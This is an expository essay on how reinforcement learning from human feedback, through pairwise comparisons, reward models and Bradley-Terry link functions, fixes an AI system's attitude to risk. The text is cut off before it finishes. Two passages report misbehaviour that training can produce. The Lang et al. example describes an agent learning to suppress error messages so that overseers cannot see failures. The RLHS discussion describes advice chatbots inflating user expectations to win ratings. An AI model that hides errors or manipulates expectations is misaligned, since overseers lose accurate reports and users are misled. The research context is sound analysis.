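# How learning values from rankings sets an AI system's attitude to risk

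## From rankings to rewards, and how attitudes to risk are described

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgements about which of its outputs are better. Developers use it for goals they cannot write down as a formula, such as a clear explanation or a tactful reply. The method became widely known with the release of ChatGPT in 2022, and developers of the leading language models (systems that produce text) have used it extensively since.

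Most of the judgements are comparisons, in which a person reads two answers to the same request and picks the better one. The choice shows which answer is better, but not by how much. The size of the difference isn't needed to find the best answer on a list, but it matters when results are uncertain, because whether a gamble is worth taking depends on how much could be won or lost. Training assigns these amounts even though the rankings don't contain them, and this gives the system an attitude to risk.

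Rethink Priorities' *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* describes a risk-averse agent as one that avoids bets with widely spread outcomes and prefers a high chance of a decent result, and a risk-seeking agent as one that tolerates a high risk of failure if the possible gain is large enough. The report argues that these attitudes matter more as systems become more autonomous. A person decides what to do with the information that a chatbot mostly supplies, but a system that carries out complex tasks with little supervision decides which risks to take.

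### The training pipeline

OpenAI established the standard three-step procedure with its InstructGPT model in 2022, and the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes it. First, developers take a model that can only continue text and train it to answer requests, using roughly 10,000 examples of requests with good responses. Next, they collect comparisons of the model's answers and use them to fit a second model, the reward model, which gives any answer a single number. InstructGPT's reward model was trained on about 33,000 prompts. Finally, the first model answers new prompts (31,000 for InstructGPT), the reward model scores the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely.

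The middle step differs from ordinary reinforcement learning, in which an engineer writes the reward by hand, for example one point for every second that a pole stays balanced on a cart. In *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023) trace the alternative to 2011 work on preference-based reinforcement learning, which aimed to infer the objective from qualitative feedback instead of numerical rewards. The algorithm in the last step still needs numerical rewards, so there has to be some way of producing them.

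A reward model is usually a language model with a small extra layer that turns its internal state into a single score, the reward. Training raises the reward of the answer a person chose relative to that of the answer they rejected. To connect rewards with choices, developers assume the Bradley-Terry model, in which the log-odds of preferring one answer to another equal the difference between their rewards. As Lambert points out, adding the same constant to every reward leaves the predicted choices unchanged, because they depend only on these differences.

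Some annotators also rate how much better one response is than the other. Anthropic's early interface for collecting comparisons had an eight-point scale, running from "A is much better" to "B is much better". According to Lambert in *Lecture 8*, a talk from the course that accompanies the textbook, almost everyone reduces such answers to "chosen" and "rejected" before training. This discards the rough measure of how far apart the two responses are.

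The system that the last step trains is called the policy: a rule that gives each possible answer a probability. Write x for a prompt, y for an answer, r(x, y) for the reward, π for the policy and π₀ for the model at the start of this step. Training looks for the policy that maximizes

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀).

The first term is the expected reward, the average score over prompts and the policy's answers. The second is a penalty for moving away from the starting model. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is the average, over the policy's answers, of the logarithm of the ratio of π's probability for the answer to π₀'s. It is zero when the two models behave identically, and the weight β sets the size of the penalty per unit of divergence. Developers include the penalty because the reward model is only a proxy for what people want, and a policy trained to maximize the reward without this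 penalty tends to find answers that score well but serve people badly.

Training recipes have grown since 2022. Tülu 3, an openly documented recipe from the Allen Institute for AI, uses about a million instruction examples and a million preference pairs, followed by a short stage on about 10,000 prompts whose answers a program can check. The last training stage of DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 combines checkable problems with preference-based reward models. Other methods train the policy directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. Comparisons are now one of several sources of training signal, but they remain the main one for qualities that no program can check.

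The reward values affect how training treats risk, because training maximises expected reward. A policy that produces an excellent answer half the time and a dreadful one half the time has an expected reward equal to the average of the two rewards. Training favours it over a policy that always produces a mediocre answer if that average is higher than the mediocre answer's reward.

### Order, distance and von Neumann-Morgenstern utility

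Ordinal information ranks outcomes from worse to better, while cardinal information also gives the relative sizes of the gaps between them. Any numbers that keep the order represent ordinal information equally well, so averages of such numbers are meaningless. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) gives an example in which one gamble has two equally likely outcomes, numbered 2 and 4, and another has two numbered 0 and 5. The first gamble has the higher average, 3 compared with 2.5. Replacing the 5 with 10 leaves the order of the four outcomes unchanged but raises the second gamble's average to 5, which is now the higher of the two.

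Frank Ramsey in 1926, and John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern in 1944, showed how to use gambles to measure the gaps between ranked options. For example, someone might prefer a holiday in Cardiff to one in Bangkok, and Bangkok to Amsterdam. An experimenter offers them a choice between Bangkok for certain and a lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam, and varies the chance of Cardiff until they find the two equally good. If that happens when the chance is 3/4, Bangkok has a value of 3/4 on a scale where Amsterdam is 0 and Cardiff is 1, since 1/4 × 0 + 3/4 × 1 = 3/4.

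This measurement presupposes that the person ranks lotteries by expected utility, the sum of each outcome's utility times its probability. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an agent's preferences have this form exactly when they satisfy four conditions:

- Completeness: the agent can compare any two lotteries, finding one better or both equally good.
- Transitivity: an agent who ranks a first lottery at least as high as a second, and the second at least as high as a third, ranks the first at least as high as the third.
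- Continuity: if one outcome lies between two others, some lottery over those two is exactly as good as the one in between.
- Independence: mixing two lotteries with the same chance of the same third thing leaves the order between them unchanged.

The resulting scale is unique except for its zero point and unit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) compares it to temperature, where multiplying by 9/5 and adding 32 converts Celsius to Fahrenheit. The holiday scale could also run from 1 for Amsterdam to 5 for Cardiff, but then Bangkok must get 4, because changing the zero point or unit doesn't change the ratios of the gaps between values.

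People do not always satisfy the conditions. The best-known violation, identified by the French economist Maurice Allais, concerns independence. In one version, one ticket is drawn from a hundred. The first option pays $2,400 on every ticket. The second pays $2,500 on 33 tickets, $2,400 on 66 and nothing on the last. Many people take the certain $2,400. If those 66 tickets instead pay nothing under both options, many of the same people switch to the chance of $2,500, even though both options changed in the same way. No assignment of utilities to the three sums fits both choices.

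The theorem matters for RLHF because it is the usual justification for representing a person's preferences as a single number. Lambert doubts that the justification holds, because annotators' preferences drift during the work, depend on how the interface presents the options, and can be circular when the options are complex. These objections are fair, but a more basic problem is that the theorem takes preferences among lotteries as its input, whereas annotators ordinarily compare two finished answers. Even an annotator with perfectly consistent preferences would supply a ranking of the answers and little else.

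Reports such as "much better" do not fill the gap on their own. How strongly someone feels about two certain outcomes is a different fact from which gambles they would accept, and a report of the first is evidence about the second only with a further assumption. *Expected utility* (2002) recounts warnings against this inference from two founders of modern decision theory. Leonard Savage cautioned against confusing von Neumann-Morgenstern utility with the older notion of utility in riskless situations, and Kenneth Arrow called cardinal utility under certainty "a meaningless concept". The argument here does not require a claim as strong as Arrow's.

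### Risk attitude as curvature

The certainty equivalent of a gamble is the sure amount that an agent finds as good as the gamble. The risk premium is the gamble's average payoff minus the certainty equivalent, or what the agent would give up on average to avoid the risk. Suppose three agents face a fair coin flip between $0 and $100, which pays $50 on average. All three maximize expected reward, but their reward rises with money along different curves.

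| Reward from x dollars | Expected reward of the flip | Certainty equivalent | Risk premium | Attitude to risk in money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| √x | 5 | $25 | $25 | averse |
| x | 50 | $50 | $0 | neutral |
| x² | 5,000 | about $70.71 | about −$20.71 | seeking |

All three agents are risk-neutral in reward and differ only in the curve from money to reward. A curve that flattens out makes the agent averse to risk in money, a curve that steepens makes it seek risk, and a straight line makes it neutral. The flattening case follows from Jensen's inequality (1906): when a curve bends downwards, the average of its heights at several points is never greater than its height at the average point.

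Economists quantify the bend in a utility curve u with the Arrow-Pratt measure, −u″(x)/u′(x), where u′ and u″ are the curve's first and second derivatives. For the square root it equals 1/(2x), so the agent becomes less averse to a gamble of fixed size as its wealth grows. The measure doesn't depend on the zero point or unit of utility, but it does depend on which quantity x represents. *Foundations of Risk Aversion* (2016) argues that the right scale for x is in general something other than money.

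The term "risk-neutral" is therefore of little use unless one specifies the quantity, such as dollars, lives or hours. If the dollars in the table were lives, the first agent would rather save 26 people for certain than take an even chance of saving 100 or none, although the gamble saves 50 on average. A reward based on time can instead make an agent seek risk. Suppose the reward for finishing a task after t hours is 1/(1 + t), which drops steeply at first and then levels off. An even chance of finishing at once or after ten hours has an expected reward of 6/11, the same as finishing for certain in 50 minutes. The agent would therefore prefer this gamble, which takes five hours on average, to a certain one-hour wait, even if the developer wrote the formula only to encourage promptness.

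Curvature is one possible source of caution among others. In *Risk and Tradeoffs*, Buchak describes two people who prefer $50 to a coin flip between nothing and $100. Alice needs exactly $50 for a bus ticket and has little use for more. Bob values the second $50 as much as the first but dislikes the thought of ending up with nothing. Buchak represents Bob's attitude by weighting probabilities. A gamble is worth its worse outcome plus r(p) times the gain from the worse outcome to the better, where p is the chance of the better outcome and r is a function that expresses the agent's attitude to risk itself. If r(p) = p² and Bob's utility is a straight line, the flip is worth $25 to him, the same as to the square-root agent in the table. The two agents agree on every gamble between nothing and a prize. But if both outcomes of the flip rise by $100, it is worth about $146 to the square-root agent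 and $125 to Bob.

Buchak holds that expected utility theory must combine the two attitudes. Alaoui and Penta (2025), in *What's in a u?*, argue that even within the theory the diminishing value of money is only one input to a person's risk attitude, and that a separate attitude to "pure risk" is another. At least with the KL penalty left aside, the formula for training a policy on expected reward weights each reward by its plain probability, which is Buchak's rule with r(p) = p. That formula has no separate term for Bob's kind of caution, so a developer who wants it would have to imitate it through the rewards.

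### Three outcomes and a missing number

Suppose everyone agrees that outcome C is better than B and B is better than A. Setting the utility of A at 0 and of C at 1 uses up the free choice of zero point and unit. The utility of B can then be any number strictly between 0 and 1, so the utilities (0, 0.5, 1), (0, 0.9, 1) and (0, 0.1, 1) all fit the ranking equally well.

If A has a utility of 0 and C has a utility of 1, an even chance of A or C has an expected utility of 0.5. An agent that assigns B a utility of 0.5 is indifferent between B and this gamble. An agent that assigns B 0.9 takes B, and would switch to the gamble only if the chance of C rose above 90%. An agent that assigns B 0.1 takes the gamble, and would still do so if the chance of C were only 11%. B's utility is the chance of C at which the agent is indifferent between B and the gamble. These three agents have different attitudes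 to risk, but comparing A with B, B with C or A with C can't distinguish them because they all rank the outcomes in the same order.

The same thing can happen inside the training pipeline. Suppose a policy facing a hard question can either give a cautious partial answer, which is always B, or attempt a full solution, which is correct (C) half the time and confidently wrong (A) the other half. Annotators who compare the finished answers in pairs will rank C over B and B over A, perhaps unanimously. If the reward model scores B at 0.9 on a scale where A is 0 and C is 1, training pushes the policy towards the cautious answer, again ignoring the KL penalty. If it scores B at 0.1, training pushes the policy towards the attempt. Nobody asked the annotators about the odds, so they never said which option they would prefer. The reward model still gives B a definite score, which must come from something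 other than a stated preference between the two options.

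## What comparisons can and cannot reveal about risk

More comparisons of the same kind may never settle where B lies between A and C. Whether they do depends on what annotators compare and how they make mistakes. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023) worked out how much of a reward each kind of feedback would determine if developers had an unlimited supply of it. A real dataset of the same kind can't determine more than that, so any number that unlimited data would leave open has to come from an assumption.

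In a task with many steps, such as a robot crossing a room, a trajectory is the full record of the situations the robot passes through and the actions it takes. Its return is the sum of the rewards for its steps, usually discounted by multiplying each reward by a factor γ between 0 and 1 for every step of delay. Annotators see two trajectories, or fragments of them, and pick the better one. A chatbot answering one question is the special case with only one step.

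### Rankings without mistakes

If annotators always pick the trajectory with the higher return, enough comparisons give a complete ranking. This ranking is all the agent needs in a fully predictable environment, because it can choose the top trajectory. But in a random environment, the same action can lead to different trajectories, so the agent has to weigh the good ones against the bad ones.

*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) gives a minimal example. A safe action always earns 0, while a risky action is equally likely to win or lose, and a loss earns −10. The risky action is the better choice if a win earns 11, for an average of 0.5, but not if a win earns 9, for an average of −0.5. In both cases, annotators would rank the win above the safe result and the safe result above the loss, so even infinitely many error-free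 comparisons of these outcomes can't show which action the agent should take.

The freedom a faultless ranking leaves in the rewards depends on the task. Theorem 3.10 of Skalse and colleagues gives the two extremes. At one extreme, the rewards for single steps can change in any way that preserves their order and keeps zero at zero. Zero stays fixed because annotators can also compare a step with an empty fragment, in which nothing happens. The example with the win and the loss is of this kind, since the task ends after one action and any positive value for the win fits the ranking. At the other extreme, only the unit of reward remains free. This happens when an agent repeatedly chooses between one action with reward 1 and another with reward 1 + γ. Taking the lesser action twice returns 1 + γ, the same as taking the better action once, so annotators will report a tie, which fixes the ratio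 between the two rewards.

### Trade-offs over time, reused for gambles

When annotators rank sums of rewards, their rankings can show how much better one outcome is than another, but these differences reflect trade-offs over time. Suppose a delivery robot earns one reward for a small parcel and another for a large one, with no discounting, and annotators find two small deliveries exactly as good as one large delivery. If return is the sum of rewards, the reward for the large parcel must be twice the reward for the small one. Training on expected return then treats a certain small parcel as exactly as good as an even chance of a large parcel or nothing, even though the annotators never compared a certain delivery with a gamble.

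The annotators could easily disagree with this. Suppose the small parcel is worth 1 and the large one 2, and annotators care about the square root of the day's total. They would still rank finished days the same way and report the same tie, because the square root preserves order. But they would give up a guaranteed small parcel only if the chance of getting the large one were above about 71%. A risk-neutral annotator would accept any chance above 50%, yet would give identical answers to every question about finished days.

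Adding up rewards also limits which attitudes to risk training can represent. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, consider someone who prefers a reliable 5 to an even chance of 11 or nothing, even though the gamble averages 5.5. Economists model this preference with a curve that flattens as the total return rises. Skalse and Abate prove that rewards which depend only on the current step cannot in general reproduce such a curve, and can only represent straight-line changes to the return. For example, with square-root preferences, the robot's second small parcel of the day should earn about 0.41 instead of 1, but a reward based only on the current delivery can't depend on earlier ones.

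A developer can get around this by adding the running total to the information on which the reward depends. Skalse and Abate also note that for any single deterministic policy, some step-by-step reward makes that policy optimal, so a developer who already knows which cautious behaviour they want can obtain it. But their result concerns the ranking of all policies, which they consider more important in practice because training in a complex environment often ends with a policy that is not the best one.

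Clips that are too short don't even capture trade-offs over time. Suppose an agent can end a task immediately with a penalty of 10, or take a two-step detour with a penalty of 4 per step. The detour is better, with a total penalty of 8. If the penalty were 6 per step, the total would be 12 and the detour would be worse. Annotators who see only one step at a time would give the same answers in both cases, since 4 and 6 are both less than 10. Knox and colleagues use a similar construction to show that error-free comparisons of short clips can fail even without randomness.

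When a chatbot writes one answer and receives one reward for it, there is no sum over steps to determine the distances between rewards. In standard training, those distances come instead from annotators' disagreements and mistakes.

### Distances from mistakes

Researchers usually assume that annotators choose the worse of two trajectories more often when their returns are close. Skalse and colleagues use a version of this assumption called Boltzmann noise, which is the Bradley-Terry model applied to returns, with the difference in return multiplied by a constant c that is larger for more consistent annotators.

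Under this assumption the reward can be read off directly. Let annotators compare a single step, with reward r, with an empty fragment, which has a return of 0. If they prefer the step with probability P, then

r = (1/c) · ln(P / (1 − P)).

If c is known, unlimited comparisons of fragments therefore determine the reward of every step that can occur (Theorem 3.8). If annotators compare only complete trajectories, the data determine returns only up to an added constant, because there is no empty fragment to mark zero (Theorem 3.9). This constant doesn't matter for risk, since it only shifts the zero point. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) concludes that such comparisons determine the optimal policy, provided annotators see everything relevant.

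Suppose annotators compare the same outcomes A, B and C, and prefer C to B 60% of the time and B to A 90% of the time. The log-odds are about 0.41 and 2.20, which puts B 84% of the way from A to C on the reward scale. Although the annotators never compared gambles, an agent that maximizes expected reward will choose B over a gamble between A and C unless the chance of C is above 84%.

Error-free comparisons reveal only the order of the options, but an annotator's mistakes can also reveal how far apart the options are in value if they follow the right pattern. Skalse and colleagues stress that this depends "very heavily" on the exact form of the noise and on infinite data. For example, an annotator who errs in one comparison out of ten, regardless of how far apart the options are, reveals only their order. *RA-PbRL* (2024), which adds a risk-sensitive objective to learning from preferences,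 treats it as known that nobody can estimate the reward of a trajectory without knowing the link function, the curve that turns reward differences into choice probabilities.

Even a correct noise model measures only how reliably annotators prefer one certain outcome to another. Using it to choose between gambles assumes that the same scale governs both kinds of choice. This assumption holds by definition in the mathematics of Skalse and colleagues, where one return function produces the comparisons and also defines the best policy, but for people it is an empirical claim.

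### Asking about lotteries

A more direct method is to have annotators compare lotteries, which are probability distributions over trajectories. Theorem 3.12 shows that if annotators always prefer the higher expected return, unlimited comparisons determine the return up to a positive affine change, meaning everything except its zero point and unit, as in von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem.

The method does not depend on annotators making mistakes, and it can be quick. An annotator who prefers B to an even chance of A or C places B in the upper half of the scale. If they then prefer a 75% chance of C to B, B lies between 0.5 and 0.75. Each further question can halve the interval, so ten answers without error locate B to within a thousandth of the scale. However, the method assumes that annotators understand the stated odds, believe them, and rank lotteries by expected utility. The Allais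 example shows that many people do not rank lotteries this way.

### One policy for many prompts

A chatbot's developer faces a gamble even if every answer is predictable, because nobody knows which prompts users will send. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, formalize this by treating prompts as the states of the world in decision theory. An act assigns a result, or a lottery over results, to each possible state, and a language model likewise assigns a lottery over answers to each possible prompt. If someone's preferences among language models satisfy the four von Neumann-Morgenstern conditions, the sum of a model's expected rewards across prompts represents those preferences. The rewards are unique except that each prompt's rewards can be shifted by a separate constant, and all rewards can be rescaled by the same positive factor.

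Comparisons between answers to the same prompt don't supply the shared unit. Suppose a doctor and a speechwriter must each choose between two policies that are identical except that one gives a better answer to a question about drug doses and the other writes a better wedding speech. They agree about which dose answer is better and which speech is better. But the doctor values the improvement in the dose answer at 10 and the improvement in the speech at 1, while the speechwriter values them at 1 and 10. If both prompts are equally common, the first policy is better for the doctor and the second is better for the speechwriter.

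The proof of Whitfill and Slocum's Theorem 4.1 works the same way. The two people would label every pair of answers identically, so their datasets are the same. Any training algorithm that receives only these labels must return the same policy for both, and that policy is wrong for one of them. So no algorithm restricted to such data can select the most preferred policy for every possible preference and every set of available policies, even with better optimization or more data.

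The theorem rules out a method that always works, but many cases are still easy, such as when one policy gives the better answer to every prompt. Whitfill and Slocum offer some evidence that conflicts between prompts occur in training. They followed 100 validation examples through a run of direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that trains a policy directly on comparisons, and 27% of the examples ended with a higher loss than at the start. Some of this could be ordinary training noise, but it shows that a policy can improve on average while getting worse on particular prompts.

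Theorem 4.1 is consistent with the results on Boltzmann noise because its labels record only which answer is better. If annotators made mistakes in exactly the assumed way on every prompt, repeated labels would reveal the missing unit. Whitfill and Slocum doubt that annotators make mistakes this way. Nearly everyone prefers an answer without an obvious spelling error to the same answer with one, and nearly everyone prefers accurate health information to dangerous advice. The choice frequencies are about the same, although the stakes are very different. Real datasets also usually contain only one comparison of each pair, so a reward model has to infer frequencies from similar pairs. Whitfill and Slocum propose asking annotators how much they would pay for the better answer.

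### Finished outcomes and uncertain prospects

Everything said so far depends on whether the annotator is choosing between two results that have already happened or between two courses of action whose results are still uncertain. Only the second kind of choice shows directly how someone treats risk.

Schweizer and Geyer-Schulz (2023), in *Evaluating the Risk Alignment of Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Agents*, call an agent risk-aligned if it acts according to its user's attitude to risk. They designed tests in gridworlds, simple maps of squares that an agent moves around, and applied them to a well-known agent introduced by Christiano and colleagues in 2017, which learns from people's comparisons of short clips of its behaviour. Schweizer and Geyer-Schulz identify two shortcomings. The structure of the questions may keep risk information out of the data, and the learning algorithm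 does not explicitly account for risk. Their one-page abstract contains no measurements, so the size of the problem remains unclear, but the point about questions is easy to check by hand.

Suppose an agent can take a short path along a cliff, where it falls one time in ten, or a long path that is safe. Each clip shows a single walk and how it ended. Annotators will rank a quick arrival above a slow one and a slow arrival above a fall. This ranking doesn't show whether they think the time saved is worth a one-in-ten chance of falling, and more clips would only repeat it. To find out, a developer would have to show annotators both paths with their odds.

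If the developer shows annotators the paths but not the odds, they will supply their own, and their answers will reflect both their beliefs about the odds and their attitudes to risk. Suppose a coding agent can patch a known bug or rewrite the whole module. On a scale where a broken module is 0 and a successful rewrite is 1, one annotator values the patch at 0.5 and thinks the rewrite has a 40% chance of success. Another values the patch at 0.9 and thinks the chance is 80%. Both choose the patch, so their labels are identical. If the true chance is 70%, the first annotator chose the patch only out of pessimism and would switch to the rewrite on learning the true chance, but the second would still choose the patch.

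Lang and colleagues studied a related problem, in which annotators see only part of what an agent did. They model annotators as forming beliefs about the rest and comparing expected returns under those beliefs, so each comparison is in effect between two lotteries. Even if the developer knows these beliefs exactly, the comparisons can leave some returns undetermined. In one of their examples, an agent installs software and the annotator reads a log. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent suppressed error messages, so the feedback determines only the average value of the two cases, weighted by the annotator's beliefs. If the annotator thinks the cases are equally likely, a value of 5 for each fits the feedback as well as 0 for leaving error messages visible and 10 for suppressing them. An agent trained on the second pair of values would learn to hide errors.

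Even a finished piece of text can be an uncertain prospect if it contains advice. *RLHS* (2025) considers chatbots that advise users on decisions and learn from how satisfied the users are straight after the conversation. These ratings depend on what the user expects to happen, so the chatbot has an incentive to raise expectations. As a remedy, *RLHS* simulates the consequences of the user's decision and asks for the rating afterwards. This removes the user's prediction from the feedback, which is a clear gain for honesty. But the user is then rating an outcome, and no longer judging whether the risk was worth taking, unless they deliberately set the outcome aside.

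The developer partly controls whether people set the result aside. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) points out that the usual model treats a preference as a judgement of outcomes, and contrasts it with models based on the quality of decisions. Knox and colleagues observe that the usual model can therefore favour a poor decision with a lucky result, such as buying a winning lottery ticket. Their alternative is based on regret, the expected return that an agent gives up by not taking the best available actions. In the example with the win and the loss, annotators who judged by regret would prefer the risky action when a win is worth 11 and the safe action when it is worth 9, whatever the actual result. The comparisons would then contain the missing information, but only because regret, by definition, weighs chances by expected return.

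Knox and colleagues found that regret predicted people's choices better than summed reward did. But they collected those choices in a task without chance events, so the finding doesn't show how people judge a gamble that happened to pay off. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a car that earns 50 for reaching a goal and loses 50 for hitting a sheep. A tunnel sends the car out at a random exit, and the sheep stands at one of the exits. Given one drive that ended well by luck and another with better choices, annotators would prefer the first if they judge results and the second if they judge decisions.

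The researchers then tested whether they could steer people towards one standard or the other. Training annotators beforehand brought their choices close to the intended standard, and so did showing them the calculated total reward or regret for each clip. Changing only the wording of the question had significant effects for some standards and settings but not others. In a follow-up, people learned a standard in one task and then moved to a new task. For one of the standards, their choices in the new task did not conform to it, which the researchers thought might be due to fatigue. A dataset of comparisons can therefore reflect judgements of luck or judgements of decisions, depending on the instructions, and the labels look the same in both cases.

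## How Bradley-Terry turns choice frequencies into reward distances

The Bradley-Terry model uses a fixed formula to convert how often annotators choose one option over another into the distance between the two options' rewards. A different formula would fit the same frequencies but could give the trained system a different attitude to risk.

### From choices to log-odds

*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) sets out the assumptions behind the formula. Every answer has a fixed true reward. An annotator perceives this reward plus a personal error and picks the answer with the higher total. If two answers have rewards r₁ and r₂ and errors ε₁ and ε₂, the annotator picks the first when r₁ + ε₁ > r₂ + ε₂. The probability P of picking the first answer is therefore the probability that ε₂ − ε₁ is less than the reward gap, d = r₁ − r₂.

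The Bradley-Terry model assumes that this difference follows the standard logistic distribution, a bell-shaped curve with heavier tails than the normal curve. This gives

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−d)),

and solving for d gives

d = ln(P / (1 − P)).

The ratio P / (1 − P) is the odds of being preferred, so the reward gap is the log-odds. Equal rewards give even odds, and each extra unit of reward multiplies the odds by about 2.72.

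In this account, the randomness comes from which annotator gets the question. A frequency of 90% therefore means that nine in ten annotators prefer the first answer, and the reward gap reflects disagreement between people. Sun and colleagues point out that other assumptions lead to the same formula, for example that an annotator's judgement varies from one occasion to the next.

A reward model is trained on individual labels rather than choice probabilities, and training adjusts its rewards to make those labels as probable as possible. Each label adds to the loss the negative log of the probability that the model currently gives to the annotator's choice. If 90 of 100 labels favour B over A, and P is the model's probability that B is chosen, the total loss is −90 ln P − 10 ln(1 − P). This is lowest at P = 0.9, where B's reward exceeds A's by ln 9, or about 2.20. *From Approximation to Emergence*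 (Zhao, 2026) describes this procedure as logistic regression on reward differences. Zhao considers the logistic curve useful because it gives a simple loss, even though real labels also reflect fatigue, expertise and differences in values.

### Other curves through the same frequencies

The psychologist L. L. Thurstone had proposed a similar model in 1927, with normally distributed errors. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley–Terry model* (2023) treats the two as versions of one model with different link functions. In *Sign-SZPO*, Zhang and Ying (2025) also use a linear link, P = 0.5 + γd, cut off at 0 and 1, where γ is larger for more expert annotators. Using a linear link amounts to assuming that the difference between the errors is equally likely to fall anywhere between two limits.

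Suppose annotators prefer B to A 90% of the time and C to A 99% of the time. Let A's reward be 0 and, for the linear link, let γ be 1.

| Link | Assumed error difference | Rewards of A, B, C | Even chance of A or C | Agent's choice | Predicted share preferring C to B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | logistic | 0, 2.20, 4.60 | 2.30 | the gamble | 91.7% |
| Normal | normal | 0, 1.28, 2.33 | 1.16 | B | 85.2% |
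| Linear | uniform | 0, 0.40, 0.49 | 0.245 | B | 59.0% |

The same two frequencies therefore lead to opposite choices because the logistic curve has heavier tails. Large errors are more common under it, so it takes a larger reward gap to get from 90% agreement to 99%, which puts C further from B.

The rows use different units, but B's position between A and C can be compared across them. B is 48% of the way from A to C under the logistic link, 55% under the normal link and 82% under the linear link. These percentages are also the chances of C at which each agent would be indifferent between B and the gamble, so the logistic and normal agents disagree only about gambles with a chance of C between 48% and 55%. But the link could be a different curve from these three. For any point between A and C, some rising, symmetric curve passes through both frequencies and puts B there.

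*The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley–Terry model* reports that the logistic and normal models usually give very similar results in practice. With less lopsided comparisons, the links nearly agree. If B beat A 60% of the time and C beat A 75% of the time, B would be 37% of the way from A to C under the logistic link, 38% under the normal link and 40% under the linear link. So the choice of link matters most for risk when some outcomes are far apart. Sun and colleagues say that people who rate players chose the logistic form for its better empirical fit and mathematical convenience, neither of which concerns gambles.

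In its original form, the Bradley-Terry model gives every answer a positive strength u, and the probability of choosing answer 1 over answer 2 is P = u₁ / (u₁ + u₂). The reward is the logarithm of the strength. In the example, the strengths are 1, 9 and 99, and they fit the frequencies as well as the rewards do. But B is 8% of the way from A to C in strength, so an agent that maximized expected strength would give up B for a gamble with a 9% chance of C and a 91% chance of A. Even if we assume the Bradley-Terry model, the labels give no reason to average the logarithms instead of the strengths.

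### The comparison that separates the curves

The last column of the table suggests a test in which annotators compare B and C directly. *Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment* (Xu and Kankanhalli, 2024) proves that under any link that depends only on reward differences, two of the three pairwise frequencies determine the third. To find it, one converts the two known frequencies into reward gaps, combines the gaps and converts the result back into a frequency. With the logistic link, the odds of C over B are 99 divided by 9, or 11 to 1, which is 91.7%. With the normal link, the gap is 2.33 − 1.28, or about 1.04, which corresponds to 85.2%.

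For an even gamble between A and C, comparing C with B is enough to tell whether B or the gamble is better, without knowing the exact shape of the link between reward gaps and choice frequencies. If the same symmetric link applies to all three pairs, the more lopsided comparison has the larger reward gap. So if C beats B less than 90% of the time, B's reward is closer to C's than to A's, and B is better than the gamble under every such link, while the gamble is better if C beats B more than 90% of the time. Gambles at other odds require comparisons with more outcomes in between.

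The test needs many labels for the same pair. With 100 labels, the standard error of the frequency is about three percentage points, and the logistic and normal predictions are only 6.5 points apart. The first two frequencies also have sampling errors. If 98 instead of 99 of 100 annotators preferred C to A, the logistic link would also rank B above the gamble.

A typical preference dataset has only one label per pair, which isn't enough to estimate choice frequencies. A single label in favour of C is compatible with C being chosen 91.7% of the time, 85.2% of the time, or almost any other percentage. Leaderboards that rank whole chatbots are a much better source of these frequencies. Sun and colleagues cite one with 130 models and more than 1.7 million comparisons, an average of roughly 200 for each pair of models.

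Sun and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, a reward model that infers frequencies from similar answers still converges to the true rewards, up to an added constant, as the number of comparisons grows. But the proof assumes the logistic curve, so it can't be evidence for it.

*Semiparametric Preference Optimization* (Kallus, 2025) shows that pooling single labels across a whole dataset makes it possible to learn the link together with the policy. One version of the method sorts pairs by their predicted gaps and fits the rising curve that best matches the labels. This works in principle because the gap from A to C must equal the gap from A to B plus the gap from B to C. If the data contain enough triples with gaps of many sizes, only one scale satisfies all these sums, apart from its zero point and unit. The method assumes that one curve holds for every prompt and every pair.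 If errors are larger on some topics than on others, the pooled curve is an average that may be wrong for all of them.

### Frequency and importance

Thurstone's method comes from psychophysics, the study of how people perceive stimuli such as weights and sounds. Psychophysicists are interested in the reliability of a judgement for its own sake, but for a system that has to weigh risks, the importance of a difference matters more than how easily people see it.

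Whitfill and Slocum's contrast between a spelling error and dangerous medical advice can be turned into a gamble. Suppose answer A recommends a dangerous dose and contains a glaring spelling mistake, answer B corrects only the dose, and answer C corrects both. Nearly everyone notices each improvement, so B beats A 99% of the time and C beats B 99% of the time. Bradley-Terry therefore puts both reward gaps at 4.60, with B halfway between A and C. An agent that maximizes expected reward would then accept a 50% risk of recommending a dangerous dose in return for a 50% chance of removing a spelling mistake.

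The result is worse if the wrong dose is hard to spot. If only 60% of annotators prefer B to A, the gap between A and B shrinks to 0.41, and B is just 8% of the way from A to C. The agent would then accept a more than 90% chance of recommending the dangerous dose.

Sun and colleagues draw on psychological research to defend the usual assumption that answers close in value are harder to tell apart, which gives some support to frequency as a measure. The assumption is plausible when answers differ in only one respect, such as how much of an article a summary covers, because a small omission is both less important and harder to notice than a large one. But answers to real requests differ in many respects at once. The argument then works only if a given loss of value is equally noticeable whether it comes from spelling, tone or a wrong dose. Whitfill and Slocum test this directly with their questions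 about payment.

### How annotators, topics and labels stretch the scale

More consistent annotators produce larger gaps between fitted rewards, because the fitted rewards are the true ones multiplied by the annotators' consistency, c. If c is the same for all comparisons, it only changes the unit of reward and doesn't affect which gambles have the higher expected reward. Labels alone can't determine c, because more consistent annotators have the same effect on them as answers whose true rewards vary more. In an example from Sun and colleagues, where the rewards of sampled answers follow a normal distribution, about 67.5% of labels are correct when c times the standard deviation is 1. Doubling either c or the standard deviation raises this to about 77.8%.

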